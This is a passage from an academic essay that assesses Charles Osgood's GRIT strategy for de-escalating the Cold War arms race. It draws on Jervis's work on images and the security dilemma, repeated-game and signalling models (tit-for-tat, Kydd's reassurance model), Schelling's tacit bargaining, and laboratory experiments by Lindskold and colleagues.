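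Khrushchev's motives are hard to classify. Jervis notes that he put missiles in Cuba partly to increase the pressure on the Western position in West Berlin, which sounds ambitious. But he seems to have wanted that pressure for defensive reasons, to keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands and prop up East Germany. Jervis concludes that behaviour alone rarely reveals whether a state is driven by fear or ambition. Even if two states were driven only by fear, each would probably suspect that the other's friendly gestures were meant to lull it.

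Osgood's best reply is that a government using GRIT does not need to know its rival's motives in advance, because it can take small steps and see how the rival responds. He also gets some support from the teaching note, which lists when concessions are most dangerous: when the rival knows that it is an aggressor, when its demands are illegitimate, when it is strong enough to think its threats produced the concession, and when it can use what it gains to take more. A GRIT initiative is not a response to a demand, and Osgood's security rules limit what a rival can gain from it. But the Soviet Union was strong, and it might have attributed any initiative to American fear.

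Some rivals fit neither model. Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, points out that a state can be both insecure and greedy. Threats will frighten such a state and concessions may tempt it, so the best policy is probably to defend firmly with forces that pose little threat. GRIT is fairly close to this policy if the initiator gives up offensive weapons and keeps its defences strong.

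Even if fear alone drives a rivalry, GRIT may not work. Jervis describes a "deep" security dilemma in which both states would settle for security, but no gesture, however sincere, can reassure them enough. For example, if each feels safe only with a larger army than the other, at least one will always feel unsafe.

### Can conciliatory acts change the image?

Osgood believed that an opponent who reciprocates becomes more conciliatory. Psychologists explain this by people's dislike of holding beliefs that conflict with their actions. Deutsch notes that, within limits, the more people give up to take an action, the harder they work to remove their doubts about the beliefs behind it. Deciding to build an expensive missile makes a government more certain that it faces a serious threat. Likewise, a government that has cut its forces would have a motive to believe that its rival is less dangerous.

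This mechanism should be weak at the start of GRIT, when the steps require little sacrifice. It may also affect the initiator. After ten unanswered concessions, a government is heavily committed to the belief that its rival will eventually reciprocate, and may find reasons to keep believing it.

Jervis raised a more serious problem for small steps. He proposed that people can keep an established image more easily when the evidence against it arrives gradually, because they can dismiss each piece as unimportant or as an exception. The same evidence arriving all at once would force them to reconsider. If he is right, an adversary can dismiss GRIT's small steps more easily than the same concessions made together.

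In 1983 Osgood came close to admitting that a shock can be powerful. He wrote that one of the most useful things that could happen was a major nuclear accident with full television coverage, because it might save millions of lives by making people face the danger. He was discussing public complacency, and an enemy image may change differently, but this was an odd hope for someone who trusted so much in small, repeated acts.

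Osgood could answer Jervis by pointing to his own rule that a government should announce each step as part of a deliberate policy, which makes it easier to judge the steps as a group. He could also draw on an experiment that Jervis describes, in which the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman briefly showed people playing cards with the wrong colours, such as red spades. People needed a long look to recognise the first one, and some took it for a normal card. Once they had identified one correctly, they recognised others much faster. A first initiative that nobody could misread might therefore help the rival notice the smaller ones that followed.

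The other side can still dismiss any gesture as propaganda, as the Eisenhower administration did with Khrushchev's troop cuts and the Reagan administration did with Gorbachev's 1985 moratorium on nuclear tests. Nothing a rival does can change the mind of an observer who takes even its friendly acts as proof of cunning.

Even so, states do sometimes stop seeing another state as an enemy, and they certainly sometimes stop seeing one as harmless. Jervis points out that while Hitler demanded only areas where Germans lived, his actions were consistent both with wanting to unite all Germans and with having unlimited ambitions. His takeover of Czechoslovakia in March 1939 fitted only the second explanation, and it convinced the appeasers that they had to stop him. For an initiative to convince a state that its enemy is less hostile than it thought, it has to be something that a government planning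 a deception would refuse to do. Osgood's safest early steps do not meet that standard.

Jervis also advised governments to decide in advance what evidence would count against their view of a rival. A government that had done this would find it harder to explain away an initiative, but the initiator cannot make its rival do so. Deutsch observes that broken trust turns into suspicion more readily than unfounded suspicion turns into trust, so one hostile act could undo the effect of several friendly ones.

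### Where Osgood departs from equilibrium reasoning

In his 1978 article, Jervis used the prisoner's dilemma to show how cooperation depends on the payoffs and on what each side expects of the other. An equilibrium analysis takes the payoffs as given, but Osgood held that the conflict partly creates both the payoffs and the expectations, and that one side can change them by behaving differently.

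Game theorists, like Osgood, allow players to revise their beliefs when they see what others do. But they normally assume that players weigh the evidence correctly, while Osgood thought that the enemy image distorts how people weigh it. He departed further from game theory in thinking that what people want from a conflict can change as the tension falls.

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs were 5 for building alone, 3 for joint restraint, 1 for a joint build-up and 0 for restraint alone. Suppose that part of the 5 comes from the satisfaction of dominating a hated enemy. If tension falls and the payoff for building alone drops to 4, building is still the better choice whatever the other side does. If it drops to 2, the state prefers joint restraint to building alone. When both states have this preference, the game becomes an assurance game. If p is the probability that the other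 side will restrain itself, the expected payoff is 3p for restraint and 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1, for building. Restraint is therefore better if p is above one half.

So lower tension might produce no visible cooperation for some time and then suddenly make it possible. This would give an initiator a reason to be patient, but the initiator would have trouble telling a rival that would eventually change from one that never would, because both keep building in the meantime.

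Deutsch gives a reason to expect feelings and cooperation to reinforce each other. His "crude law of social relations" holds that the typical effects of a relationship also tend to produce it. For example, trust and open communication both result from cooperation and encourage it. But if the 5 mostly reflects what a state could do with a military lead, such as controlling Berlin, friendlier feelings may not lower it much.

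### Interests and the groups that live off the conflict

Horowitz argued in 1965 that advocates of unilateral initiatives expected the American and Soviet systems to grow more alike. But even if the economies converged, he argued, the conflict of national interests and the ideological rivalry would remain. The rivalry had become a standard way to motivate citizens, and it was so useful in American politics that no government could easily act as if it were over. Horowitz therefore wanted the superpowers to negotiate over trouble spots such as Berlin and Cuba first. He thought unilateral initiatives would be easier once negotiations were under way.

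Osgood could accept that the interests were real. Two governments can disagree about Berlin and still both want to avoid a nuclear war over it. The danger of their disagreement depends partly on what each thinks the other intends. Horowitz himself wrote of the "fundamental irrationality of national interests", which allows psychology some role.

His more practical objection, about domestic groups, was that initiatives might frighten arms workers more than the arms race did. These workers had been among the most belligerent groups in the United States. He doubted the prediction of Mulford Sibley, another advocate of initiatives, that the labour movement would support disarmament once political leaders had adopted it.

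Osgood did notice these interests, and remarked on how often scare campaigns about Soviet strength coincided with congressional debates on military spending. His psychology also explained why the campaigns worked. People respond more to immediate, concrete rewards, such as money from an arms contract, than to remote ones, such as avoiding a possible nuclear war. But his only remedy was enlightened leadership. Deutsch proposed overcompensating everyone who would lose from an end to the arms race, so that they would have more to gain from peace. This seems the best reply to Horowitz, although a government has no way to compensate the generals and weapons designers on the other side.

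Horowitz's last objection was that nobody had shown that rational gestures could change irrational politics. Osgood's own diagnosis strengthens this objection, because leaders who think in stereotypes seem unlikely to understand a subtle signal. The best answer is that GRIT does not depend on leaders reasoning well. It is meant to reduce tension through the same habits that drive an arms race, such as copying the other side and keeping one's beliefs consistent with one's actions. Horowitz conceded that unilateral pressure had helped to produce the Moscow–Washington hotline and the 1963 test ban. In 1965 there was little other evidence, but by 1983 Osgood could cite some fifteen years of laboratory experiments as well as the events of 1963.

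### Do governments think like individuals?

Jervis accused Osgood and Etzioni of ignoring the differences between states and individuals. He thought psychological findings could be applied to organisations, but only with great care. A president who has stopped fearing the Soviet Union must still deal with officials, legislators and allies who fear it.

Organisations can also teach people to be suspicious, and an initiative that changes one leader's mind does not change how the foreign ministry trains its staff. In one experiment that Jervis cites, advanced police students saw more violence in ambiguous pictures than beginners did. He suspected that diplomatic work had a similar effect. Britain's career diplomats overestimated German aggressiveness before the First World War, and in the 1930s people with professional experience of foreign affairs were more common among the opponents of appeasement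 than among its supporters. The same training may explain both the earlier mistake and the later sound judgement.

Governments also sometimes fail to act as one. In the late 1880s, Washington and Berlin tried to settle a dispute over Samoa while their agents on the islands provoked each other. Each government assumed that the other's agents were following orders and became more suspicious. Osgood addresses this danger by demanding tight control over every part of the policy, but the initiating government can control only its own agents.

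One defence of Osgood drops the psychological argument. *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, an article on Jervis's work, credits Jervis with showing that the security dilemma gives the spiral model a rational foundation, so hostility can spiral without any psychological error. A rational government could then respond to an initiative that made it safer or gave it new information about its rival. But this defence supports Osgood's safest early steps less, because a rational government would largely discount them.

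Glaser suggests that a state's policy can also change because the domestic balance of power shifts, even if no individual learns anything. Moderates in the rival government might use an initiative to win an argument with hardliners. Glaser cites the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, who argued that contacts between Soviet civilian reformers and West Europeans who favoured purely defensive forces influenced Gorbachev's policy on conventional arms. If initiatives work like this, the initiator should choose steps that strengthen the rival's moderates, and may have to wait for a change of leadership before getting a response. But hardliners may use the same steps to argue that their toughness is paying off.

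## What game theory says about unilateral steps

Osgood justified GRIT with psychology, but one can also judge it as a move in a game. Would a government with a realistic view of its rival ever take a conciliatory step alone, and would an equally realistic rival reciprocate?

In a single prisoner's dilemma, the answer to both questions is no. With the payoffs used earlier (5 for building alone, 3 for joint restraint, 1 for a joint build-up and 0 for restraint alone), a state does better by building, whether or not its rival builds. Showing restraint first does not help. If B sees that A has restrained itself, B gets 5 by building and only 3 by holding back, so it builds. A can foresee this, so it builds too.

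According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this kind in 1950 at RAND, which was studying game theory for its possible use in nuclear strategy. The argument holds only if the two sides choose once, but Osgood wanted to divide disarmament into many small steps, so that each side could base its next choice on what the other had just done.

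### How repetition makes restraint possible

Suppose both states follow a policy of permanent retaliation. Each restrains itself until the other builds, and from then on it always builds. Let w be the weight a state gives to a payoff in the next round compared with the same payoff now. If it keeps restraining itself, it gets 3 in every round, which is worth 3 + 3w + 3w² + …, or 3/(1 − w). If it builds, it gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + w/(1 − w). Restraint is at least as good when

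3 ≥ 5(1 − w) + w,

which means that w must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or one half.

The weight a government gives to later rounds depends on its patience and on how likely it thinks another round is. A leader who expects to lose office soon gives them little weight, as does one who believes another year of building would settle the contest. Cooperation also requires that the players not know which round is the last. If they knew, both would build in that round, so neither would have a reason to hold back in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

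Even if w is high, it is also an equilibrium for both states to keep building forever, because neither gains by being the only one to stop. Repetition therefore explains how restraint can last once it exists, but not how two states that are already racing could begin to show it. Permanent retaliation is useless to them because each has already built something that would justify the other's retaliation.

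### Tit-for-tat, mistakes and forgiveness

Tit-for-tat is a milder policy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. Anatol Rapoport, a mathematical psychologist, entered it in a computer tournament that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held around 1980. Fourteen programs and one that chose at random played repeated prisoner's dilemmas against each other. Tit-for-tat had the highest total score, even though it cannot beat an opponent in an individual match because it never defects more often than its opponent has. Its success depended on the payoffs, the other entries and Axelrod's way of scoring.

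Game Theory 101, a series of online lectures, explains how to check whether tit-for-tat can be an equilibrium. A player compares steady cooperation with alternately exploiting the other side and suffering retaliation. With the payoffs here, a player gains 2 by building once and loses 3 by accepting retaliation in the next round. Cheating therefore brings no net gain if 3w is at least 2, which means w must be at least two thirds. This condition is stricter than the one for permanent retaliation because the punishment ends sooner.

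Forgiveness matters because states make mistakes. *Game Theory 101* notes that permanent retaliation is more vulnerable to them, since a single accident ends cooperation for good. But tit-for-tat also has trouble with mistakes. If B builds by accident, A builds in the next round, while B copies A's earlier restraint. They then alternate until another mistake, which may restore restraint or leave both of them building. If mistakes in both directions are equally likely, however rare, the two states end up spending a quarter of their time in each cell of the table and average 2.25 a round, the same as if they had chosen by tossing coins.

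Such mistakes can happen in many ways in an arms race. *Arms Races and Cooperation* compares unilateral action with tacit bargaining and negotiation, and considers imperfect intelligence, problems of interpretation and control, and deliberate misrepresentation. A government may miss or misunderstand a rival's reduction, or its own navy may act in a way that contradicts a reduction the government has made.

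A state can break the cycle by not retaliating against some hostile moves. Player, in *The Morality and Practicality of Tit for Tat*, turns to this variant, called generous tit-for-tat, because of moral and practical doubts about strict retaliation. But too much generosity gives the rival a reason to build. Suppose A overlooks a fraction g of B's hostile moves, and B is very patient. If B builds once, it gains 2, then loses 3 in the next round with probability 1 − g. On average, B benefits from building when g exceeds one third.

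GRIT is more forgiving than tit-for-tat, which makes restraint itself depend on the rival. Osgood tied the size of the next step to the rival's response, but he wanted the steps to continue for a considerable time even if the rival did not respond. In the middle of an arms race, a state playing tit-for-tat would copy its rival's last move and go on building, while a state following GRIT would take a first step. If the rival were playing tit-for-tat, that one step would be enough to end the race.

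Against a rival that always builds, tit-for-tat gets 0 instead of 1 in the first round and then protects itself. A state that continues its initiatives loses something in every round. Osgood's defence is that the steps are small, so each loss is a fraction of what a full round of the arms race would put at stake. Small steps may also give a self-interested rival a reason to answer, because answering brings it larger concessions.

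### Why temptation grows with the stakes

Bidgood cites Wheeler's warning that temptation grows with each round of GRIT. A simple calculation shows when the warning holds. Each step is modelled as a small prisoner's dilemma, with the usual payoffs multiplied by the size of the step. Side A starts with a step of size 1 and increases the size by 1 each time side B reciprocates. If B stops reciprocating, A keeps taking steps of the same size as its last one, following a literal reading of Osgood's rules.

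B is an exploiter that values a payoff in the next round at 0.9 of the same payoff now. If it stops answering at size n, it gets 5n in that round and every later one. If it answers once more before stopping, it gives up 2n now but gets an extra 5 in every later round, worth a total of 45 now. B therefore answers as long as 2n is below 45, so it answers the first 22 steps and stops at the 23rd.

A could do much better by going back to steps of size 1 as soon as B stops answering. Suppose the steps have reached size 2 and will stay there. Answering them forever is worth 60 to B. If B stops, it gets 10 at once and then 5 a round from A's small steps, worth 55 in all, so B does better to keep answering. The difference is greater with larger steps. A would still take initiatives that B hadn't answered, as Osgood wanted, but B would lose the larger steps if it stopped answering.

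Larger stakes are therefore not a problem in themselves for a state that retaliates in proportion. Multiplying every payoff in the repeated prisoner's dilemma by ten leaves the threshold at which permanent retaliation deters cheating at one half, because the gain from cheating and the later loss grow together. Wheeler's objection is strongest when a step is so large that cheating on it could decide the whole rivalry, because there would then be no later rounds in which to punish the cheat.

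### When neither side knows what the other wants

So far B has been an exploiter, a state with prisoner's dilemma payoffs. In many rivalries, A does not know whether B is an exploiter or a cooperative state, which has assurance game payoffs. Let q be the probability that B is cooperative and will restrain itself. If A is also cooperative, restraint gives it the higher expected payoff only if q is above two thirds, as the assurance table showed.

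That threshold applies when both states choose at the same time. *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2025), a survey of models of conflict, analyses simultaneous and sequential security dilemmas separately, and the order of moves matters for GRIT. If A goes first and B can see what it does, a cooperative B will match A's choice. Restraint is still worth 4q to A, but building is now worth only 2, because it guarantees that B will build as well. Moving first therefore lowers the confidence A needs from two thirds to just over one half, which is an argument for initiatives that does not depend on psychology.

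A government that is only 40% confident should still not risk everything on going first, but it could try a smaller step and learn from the result. The political scientist Andrew Kydd worked out when this is possible in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), which cites Osgood's 1962 book and discusses Gorbachev's policy as an example. His theory rests on costly signals, which are acts that reveal a state's intentions because a state with other intentions would lose too much by taking them. He concluded that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

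Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, present a two-round version of the model. Each state knows its own type but not its rival's. The first-round payoffs are the second-round payoffs multiplied by s, which represents the stakes of the first round. A cooperative state gets 2 from joint restraint, 1 from building alone, 0 from a joint build-up and −1 from restraint alone. An exploiter gets 2 from building alone and 1 from joint restraint, and its other two payoffs are the same as a cooperative state's.

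Suppose that cooperative states restrain themselves in the first round and exploiters build. Each state then knows the other's type, so two cooperative states can safely restrain themselves in the second round. This is an equilibrium only if neither type can gain by imitating the other. Let t be each state's initial trust, the probability it assigns to its rival being cooperative.

An exploiter that pretends to be cooperative gives up s in the first round, whichever type it meets, but can then exploit a cooperative rival in the second. That chance is worth 2t on average, where t is the level of trust, so the exploiter will pretend only if s is less than 2t. A cooperative state that restrains itself gains s in the first round and 2 in the second if its rival is cooperative, but loses s if the rival is an exploiter. It will take the risk if t(s + 2) is at least (1 − t)s, so s can be no more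 than 2t/(1 − 2t) when t is below one half.

| Initial trust | Lowest stakes that expose an exploiter | Highest stakes a cooperative state will risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 30% | 0.60 | 1.50 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 4.00 |

There is always a gap between the two limits, however low the initial trust. Kydd inferred that states that want only security can always find a way to reassure each other, though distrustful states have to begin with smaller steps. In *Overcoming Mistrust* (Kydd 2000), small cooperative gestures also build trust in a game with many players. These results support Osgood's advice to start small, but for a different reason. Osgood thought small steps would gradually correct distorted images, whereas Kydd's players have no distorted images and draw the right conclusions from what they see.

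Reassurance fails when the stakes of the first round fall outside these limits. If they are too low, exploiters sometimes restrain themselves too, hoping to cheat when more is at stake. If they are too high and trust is low, neither side restrains itself. Offensive realists, who think that states must assume the worst about each other, argue that governments almost never find stakes between these extremes. The table gives this argument some support. At 10% trust, the first round must be worth between a fifth and a quarter of the second, and a government would have to judge its rival's preferences very precisely to hit that range.

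Kydd's optimism also depends on an assumption, spelled out by Yoder and Haynes, that both types lose equally when a rival exploits their restraint. In the payoff tables used earlier, a cooperative state that restrains itself alone gets 0 instead of 2, while an exploiter gets 0 instead of 1, so the exploiter risks less by pretending to cooperate. With those payoffs, the same two-round calculation yields no suitable stakes when trust is below about 43%. A government that is 40% confident would have to rely on steps that exploiters sometimes reciprocate too.

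### How much an answer should change A's mind

Suppose A starts out 40% confident that B is cooperative. A thinks a cooperative state would answer an initiative 90% of the time and an exploiter 30% of the time. In 100 such cases, A would expect 36 answers from cooperative states (90% of 40) and 18 from exploiters (30% of 60). If B answers, the probability that it is cooperative is therefore 36 out of 54, or 67%, which is exactly the confidence A needs for full restraint in the simultaneous assurance game. A second answer raises the probability to 86%.

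Silence lowers A's confidence that the other state is cooperative by more than an answer raises it. A would expect 4 silences from cooperative states and 42 from exploiters, so its confidence falls to 9%. The table gives the results for exploiters that answer more or less often.

| How often exploiters answer | A's confidence after one answer | After two answers | After one silence |
|---|---|---|---|
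| 90% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 60% | 50% | 60% | 14% |
| 30% | 67% | 86% | 9% |
| 10% | 86% | 98% | 7% |

In the top row, exploiters reciprocate as often as cooperative states, so A learns nothing from B's response. This is likely to happen when reciprocating requires little sacrifice. Any government can respond to a tour by American musicians with a tour of its own, whatever it is planning, but it will be less willing to scrap bombers that it hopes to use. Likewise, B learns very little about A from A's safest steps, while the steps that would convince B could leave A exposed if B is hostile.

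Osgood hoped that a long series of small steps would make up for this, and it might. If cooperative states answer 90% of the time and exploiters 80%, one answer barely changes A's confidence that the other state is cooperative, but ten in a row raise it from 40% to 68%. However, this assumes that each answer is independent evidence. An exploiter that has decided to play along until the stakes are high will answer all ten, so A learns no more from ten answers than from one.

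The same calculation can be applied to Osgood's advice to carry on without a response. If a cooperative rival answers 90% of initiatives and an exploiter 30%, as in the example, three silences in a row would reduce A's confidence that its rival is cooperative to about 0.2%, and a sensible government would stop long before that. But if Osgood was right about enemy images, even a cooperative rival will distrust the first few initiatives. Suppose it answers only 40% of them, and an exploiter 10%. One silence then lowers A's confidence from 40% to 31%, and three lower it to 16%, while a single answer would raise it from 40% to 73%. Persistence makes much more sense on these assumptions. The disagreement over persistence is largely about how often a well-meaning but suspicious government would fail to respond.

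A and B may also disagree about how much of a sacrifice a step is. *Roundtable XI-4* (Jervis, Stein and colleagues, 2019) discusses *Trusting Enemies* (2018), in which Wheeler argued that a signal is costly only if the receiver thinks so. The Eisenhower administration, for instance, saw no sacrifice in Khrushchev's troop cuts. Wheeler thought leaders could overcome this problem by meeting in person and forming a bond in which they stop calculating the risk of betrayal. Of his three main cases, only the American–Soviet one at the end of the Cold War produced both such trust and an agreement.

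In the same discussion, the political scientist Janice Gross Stein offered a counterexample. Anwar Sadat of Egypt and Menachem Begin of Israel disliked each other intensely. Yet when Sadat travelled to Israel, most of its senior leaders correctly understood that he wanted peace, and withdrawal from the Sinai became a serious option for the first time. Two years of hard bargaining led to an agreement that has lasted. The agreement did not require personal trust, but Sadat's visit was far bolder than the small, safe steps Osgood wanted to begin with.

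### Schelling on restraint without trust

Thomas Schelling thought enemies could restrain each other without trust, and that openly acknowledging their distrust might even help. Ancient despots who hated each other had exchanged hostages and drunk from the same glass. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, Schelling (2005) pointed to the moratorium on nuclear tests then in force. Nobody had signed a treaty or agreed to inspections. Each side was probably holding off because it expected that if it resumed testing, the other would too. Schelling saw this expectation as the main sanction behind any arms control agreement. He suggested that a government might "simply do it and dare the other side to do likewise".

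He found other examples of restraint that the two sides had never negotiated. American bombers on patrol stayed behind lines that the Soviet Union could presumably recognise. Neither side jammed the other's military communications or assassinated its leaders. *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control* (2011) similarly defines tacit bargaining as an attempt to influence another state's policy through behaviour instead of diplomatic exchanges, where the desired outcome requires some voluntary action by both states.

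Schelling's restraint resembles GRIT, but it continues only as long as the other side matches it. In that respect it is closer to tit-for-tat, and it was just as vulnerable to defection. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, the United States followed within weeks.

Schelling and Osgood also gave conflicting advice on how to choose steps. Schelling wanted simple limits, preferably all-or-none, because governments that are not talking to each other have to recognise a limit from behaviour alone. He expected a halt to all tests to last longer than one in which each side chose which sizes and altitudes to give up. Osgood wanted initiatives to vary and left the form of the other side's response open. With Osgood's approach, B can more easily find a step it is willing to take, but A has more trouble telling whether B has taken it than with Schelling's simple limits.

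Schelling's aim was stability, which could require more of some weapons. The United States might spend heavily on missile submarines, for example, because they can survive an attack and so do not need to fire in a hurry. But Schelling admitted that the Soviet Union might not understand the motive, so he agreed with Osgood that a government needs a consistent policy that it explains openly. If its budget, speeches and deployments conflict, the other side cannot tell what the government is inviting it to match.

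He also saw a use for disclosure. Suppose each side feels safe as long as the other has no more than twice as many missiles. Both can stay at a modest level if they know the true numbers, but otherwise each may keep building to avoid falling too far behind a force that doesn't exist. A government might gain by showing its rival that it has fewer missiles than the rival fears, provided it can do so without revealing where they are. This would be a good GRIT initiative, although the government would lose the chance to bluff.

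### Rapoport's objection

Some game theorists disliked how strategists used their subject. *Explaining the Long Peace* (Zagare, 2017) describes a backlash that included Rapoport and Oskar Morgenstern, a founder of game theory. In *Strategy and Conscience* (1964), Rapoport questioned the theory's idea of rationality as well as the misuse of its models. He thought it obviously rational for both players in a prisoner's dilemma to cooperate. If the usual theory led them both to a worse result, he argued, this "forces a reexamination of our concept of rational decision".

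Schelling reviewed Rapoport's book and was unimpressed. According to Amadae's *Can Game Theory Combat Discrimination?*, he objected that Rapoport wanted to call cooperation rational "even though individual incentives go the other way". Amadae thinks Schelling missed the main point. It may be foolish to assume that others will act on conscience, but teaching students and officials that acting on conscience is irrational may lead them to expect selfishness and build institutions that produce it.

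Schelling had the stronger argument about the single prisoner's dilemma. A government cannot make its rival show restraint by adopting a different definition of rationality. Tit-for-tat, Rapoport's own entry in Axelrod's tournament, works without a different definition because it makes cooperation advantageous. Much of GRIT can be explained in the same way. Going first can help two cooperative states coordinate, larger concessions can reward an exploitative state for reciprocating, and a well-chosen step can reveal what a rival wants.

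Rapoport's worry about what people learn from game theory does bear on Osgood's remaining claim, that a government may come to want different things because of its rival's conduct and its own. Game theorists could write one payoff table for before the initiatives and another for after, as in the earlier example where falling tension turned a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. But they would need evidence from outside the theory to know whether conciliatory steps ever change two governments' payoffs in this way.

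## Laboratory tests

From the late 1960s, psychologists tested GRIT by having people, mostly students, play a repeated prisoner's dilemma for points. The subjects thought they were playing against another person, but the experimenters had programmed the opponent's choices. This let the experimenters give some subjects a conciliatory opponent and others a competitive one, and compare how often the subjects cooperated. Researchers can't make the same comparison for the Cold War, because they can't observe the same year under a different American policy.

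Most of these experiments used the simplest version of the game, with two choices in every round and the same payoffs throughout. An opponent can cooperate more often but cannot make a larger concession than before, so the game leaves out the "graduated" part of GRIT, in which concessions gradually grow. Arms-race games are closer to what Osgood had in mind because each player holds a stock of missiles and decides how many to convert to peaceful use, so a concession can be large or small. Marc Pilisuk and Paul Skolnick used one of these games in 1968 to test his proposal.

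In a later version, described in *Experimenting with the Arms Race* (Pilisuk, 1984), players could ask to inspect the other side's armaments before the move that decided the payoffs, and the other side could refuse. A player could also launch a surprise attack, which Pilisuk called "sudden death". He was interested in how players used inspection to communicate their intentions. A refusal in a game like this can be informative, but it is also ambiguous, since the player might be hiding weapons or might be afraid of showing how few it has.

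### Does earlier toughness help?

Svenn Lindskold, a psychologist at Ohio University, ran most of the later experiments. Over about ten years he and his colleagues varied the order of moves, the wording of the conciliatory message and the kind of people who received it. In 1978 he reviewed the laboratory research and concluded that it was favourable to Osgood.

One early experiment dealt with what should happen before conciliation begins. Lindskold, Bennett and Wayner (1976), in *Retaliation level as a foundation for subsequent conciliation*, had sixty women play a modified prisoner's dilemma. At first the women sent threats that the opponent would lose ten points if it did not cooperate. When a woman carried out her threat, the opponent retaliated by taking 0, 5, 10 or 20 points from her, depending on the experimental condition. After the first such exchange, the opponent took over sending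 messages, and it made and kept a series of promises to cooperate.

Women who had met equal retaliation, losing ten points for ten, cooperated more in the first block of promises than women who had lost five or twenty. This result fits Osgood's second rule, which calls for a response of suitable size to a limited attack. The opponent may have seemed easy to exploit after the smaller penalty and vindictive after the larger one.

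But promises from the opponent that had never retaliated were not significantly less effective than promises from the one that had retaliated equally. This result makes it harder to argue that a government has to prove its toughness before anyone will take its conciliation seriously. It does not show that retaliation is unnecessary, because if the sixty women were divided evenly, each condition had only fifteen, and an experiment that small reliably detects only large differences.

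The advantage of equal retaliation also faded. Lindskold and colleagues thought this was because the opponent kept cooperating even when a woman took advantage of a promise. Competing earned her more in that round and did not reduce what she could get in the next. Other experiments of the period had also found that people often exploit an opponent that cooperates whatever they do. Osgood wanted a government to keep making conciliatory moves even if the other side did not respond, but in the laboratory an opponent that kept cooperating and never retaliated lost some of its influence.

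### GRIT against three other strategies

In the most informative experiment, the GRIT partner had some ability to retaliate. In *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals*, Lindskold and Collins (1978) had 32 groups and 32 individuals each play thirty rounds against one of four programmed strategies.

The GRIT strategy began with a general statement of intent, announced its specific choices, and retaliated to some extent when a subject exploited it. A competitive strategy also made announcements, but used them to deceive. The third strategy was tit-for-tat without verbal communication, and the fourth was a control that cooperated half the time.

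GRIT produced more cooperation than any of the other three strategies, from groups as well as from individuals. The size of its lead matters less than which strategy it beat. The control was easy to beat because it cooperated half the time regardless of what the subject did, which gave the subject no reason to cooperate. With the payoffs used earlier, cooperating against it earns an average of 1.5 points a round and competing earns 3. The deceitful strategy was not much harder to beat, since anyone who has been cheated a few times will stop believing its announcements.

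Tit-for-tat was a serious competitor, because a subject who understood it would do best by cooperating until close to the end. GRIT still did better, but the GRIT partner explained itself while the tit-for-tat partner was silent, and the two also chose their moves by different rules. GRIT's advantage might have come from its extra forgiveness or from its explanations. A tit-for-tat partner that announced its rule ("I will do whatever you did last time") would have separated these possibilities, and might well have matched GRIT.

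In the last ten rounds, all four strategies switched to consistent cooperation without any announcements. By the end of that block, the differences in how much subjects cooperated had disappeared. This could have happened in two ways, with opposite implications for Osgood. Subjects who had faced the other strategies may have become more cooperative after several rounds of good behaviour, which would support his belief in persistence. Or subjects who had faced GRIT may have noticed that their partner no longer retaliated and begun to exploit it, as in the 1976 experiment. Either way, twenty rounds of GRIT did not give the partner a reputation that lasted much beyond the next ten. If GRIT had changed how subjects saw their partner, as Osgood hoped it would change how governments saw each other, some of the difference would probably have survived.

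The result for groups was encouraging because, as Lindskold and Collins pointed out, earlier research had found groups to be less conciliatory than individuals in how they tried to influence others, and sometimes less cooperative. A government is also more like a group than a single student. But the sample was small. If it was divided evenly, eight groups and eight individuals faced each strategy. The groups also thought they were facing one person, so the experiment did not test the harder case of two groups that distrust each other.

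### What the announcement adds

In 1981 Lindskold and Michael Finch compared different ways of announcing conciliation. A GRIT announcement did better than a conditional offer. This supports Osgood's seventh rule, which is to invite the other side to reciprocate without making the initiative depend on it. When both sides choose at the same time, a subject whose opponent says "I will cooperate if you will" still has to guess what the opponent will do next.

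Bunn and Holloway's review of American and Soviet history favoured conditional offers instead. The two findings can both be right. Governments choose when to make a conditional offer, and they probably make one when private talks have already suggested that the other side will accept. In the laboratory, the experimenter decides who receives which message, so conditional offers don't have this advantage. This is a reason to trust the laboratory more on the narrow question of wording. But governments can also use conditional offers to specify what they want and check whether they got it, which is hardly necessary in a two-choice game.

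A 1986 experiment tested which elements of the GRIT message were essential, but the effects were weak. So there is decent evidence that a partner who announces cooperative moves and then makes them gets more cooperation, but little evidence about which words in the announcement matter. Osgood gave detailed advice about how to phrase an initiative, and a government could probably depart from much of it without harm.

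### Apologies and aid

Barkat (2018), in *Reaching for ripeness*, measured attitudes rather than cooperative choices, which are weak evidence of whether people have changed their minds about an opponent. He put people into simulations of intractable conflicts, some over resources and others over identity. The other side then made a unilateral conciliatory gesture toward some groups, either economic aid or an apology. Barkat looked for changes he took as signs that a party was ready to negotiate: more empathy and less distrust, anger, aggression, hostile withdrawal, competitive thinking and blaming of the other side.

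An apology and aid both helped in the identity conflict. In the resource conflict, an apology improved five of the six measures, and aid did no better. Aid did not increase empathy there, while an apology increased it in both kinds of conflict. People in the identity conflict had trusted the other side less and attributed worse motives to it than people in the resource conflict had.

Barkat's study is the laboratory evidence closest to Osgood's psychological argument, because the participants had at least been told that they had an enemy. The result fits poorly with the theory of costly signals. Aid uses up resources and an apology does not, so an observer who judged intentions by sacrifice should have found the aid more convincing. An apology may still require a sacrifice, of pride or of a legal position. People in a simulation may also be more willing than foreign ministry officials to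 take kind words at face value, because they will not have to live with the consequences of being wrong. Barkat's measures do not show the reciprocal concession that GRIT requires, since a party can be willing to negotiate without having given anything up.

### A check from research on trust

Nearly all of these experiments depend on the assumption that people cooperate more when they expect the other side to cooperate. If that were false, GRIT could make a government look trustworthy and still gain it nothing. Balliet and Van Lange (2012) tested this assumption in *Trust, Conflict, and Cooperation*, a meta-analysis (a statistical combination of many studies) of 212 results from prisoner's dilemmas and similar games played between 1960 and 2011.

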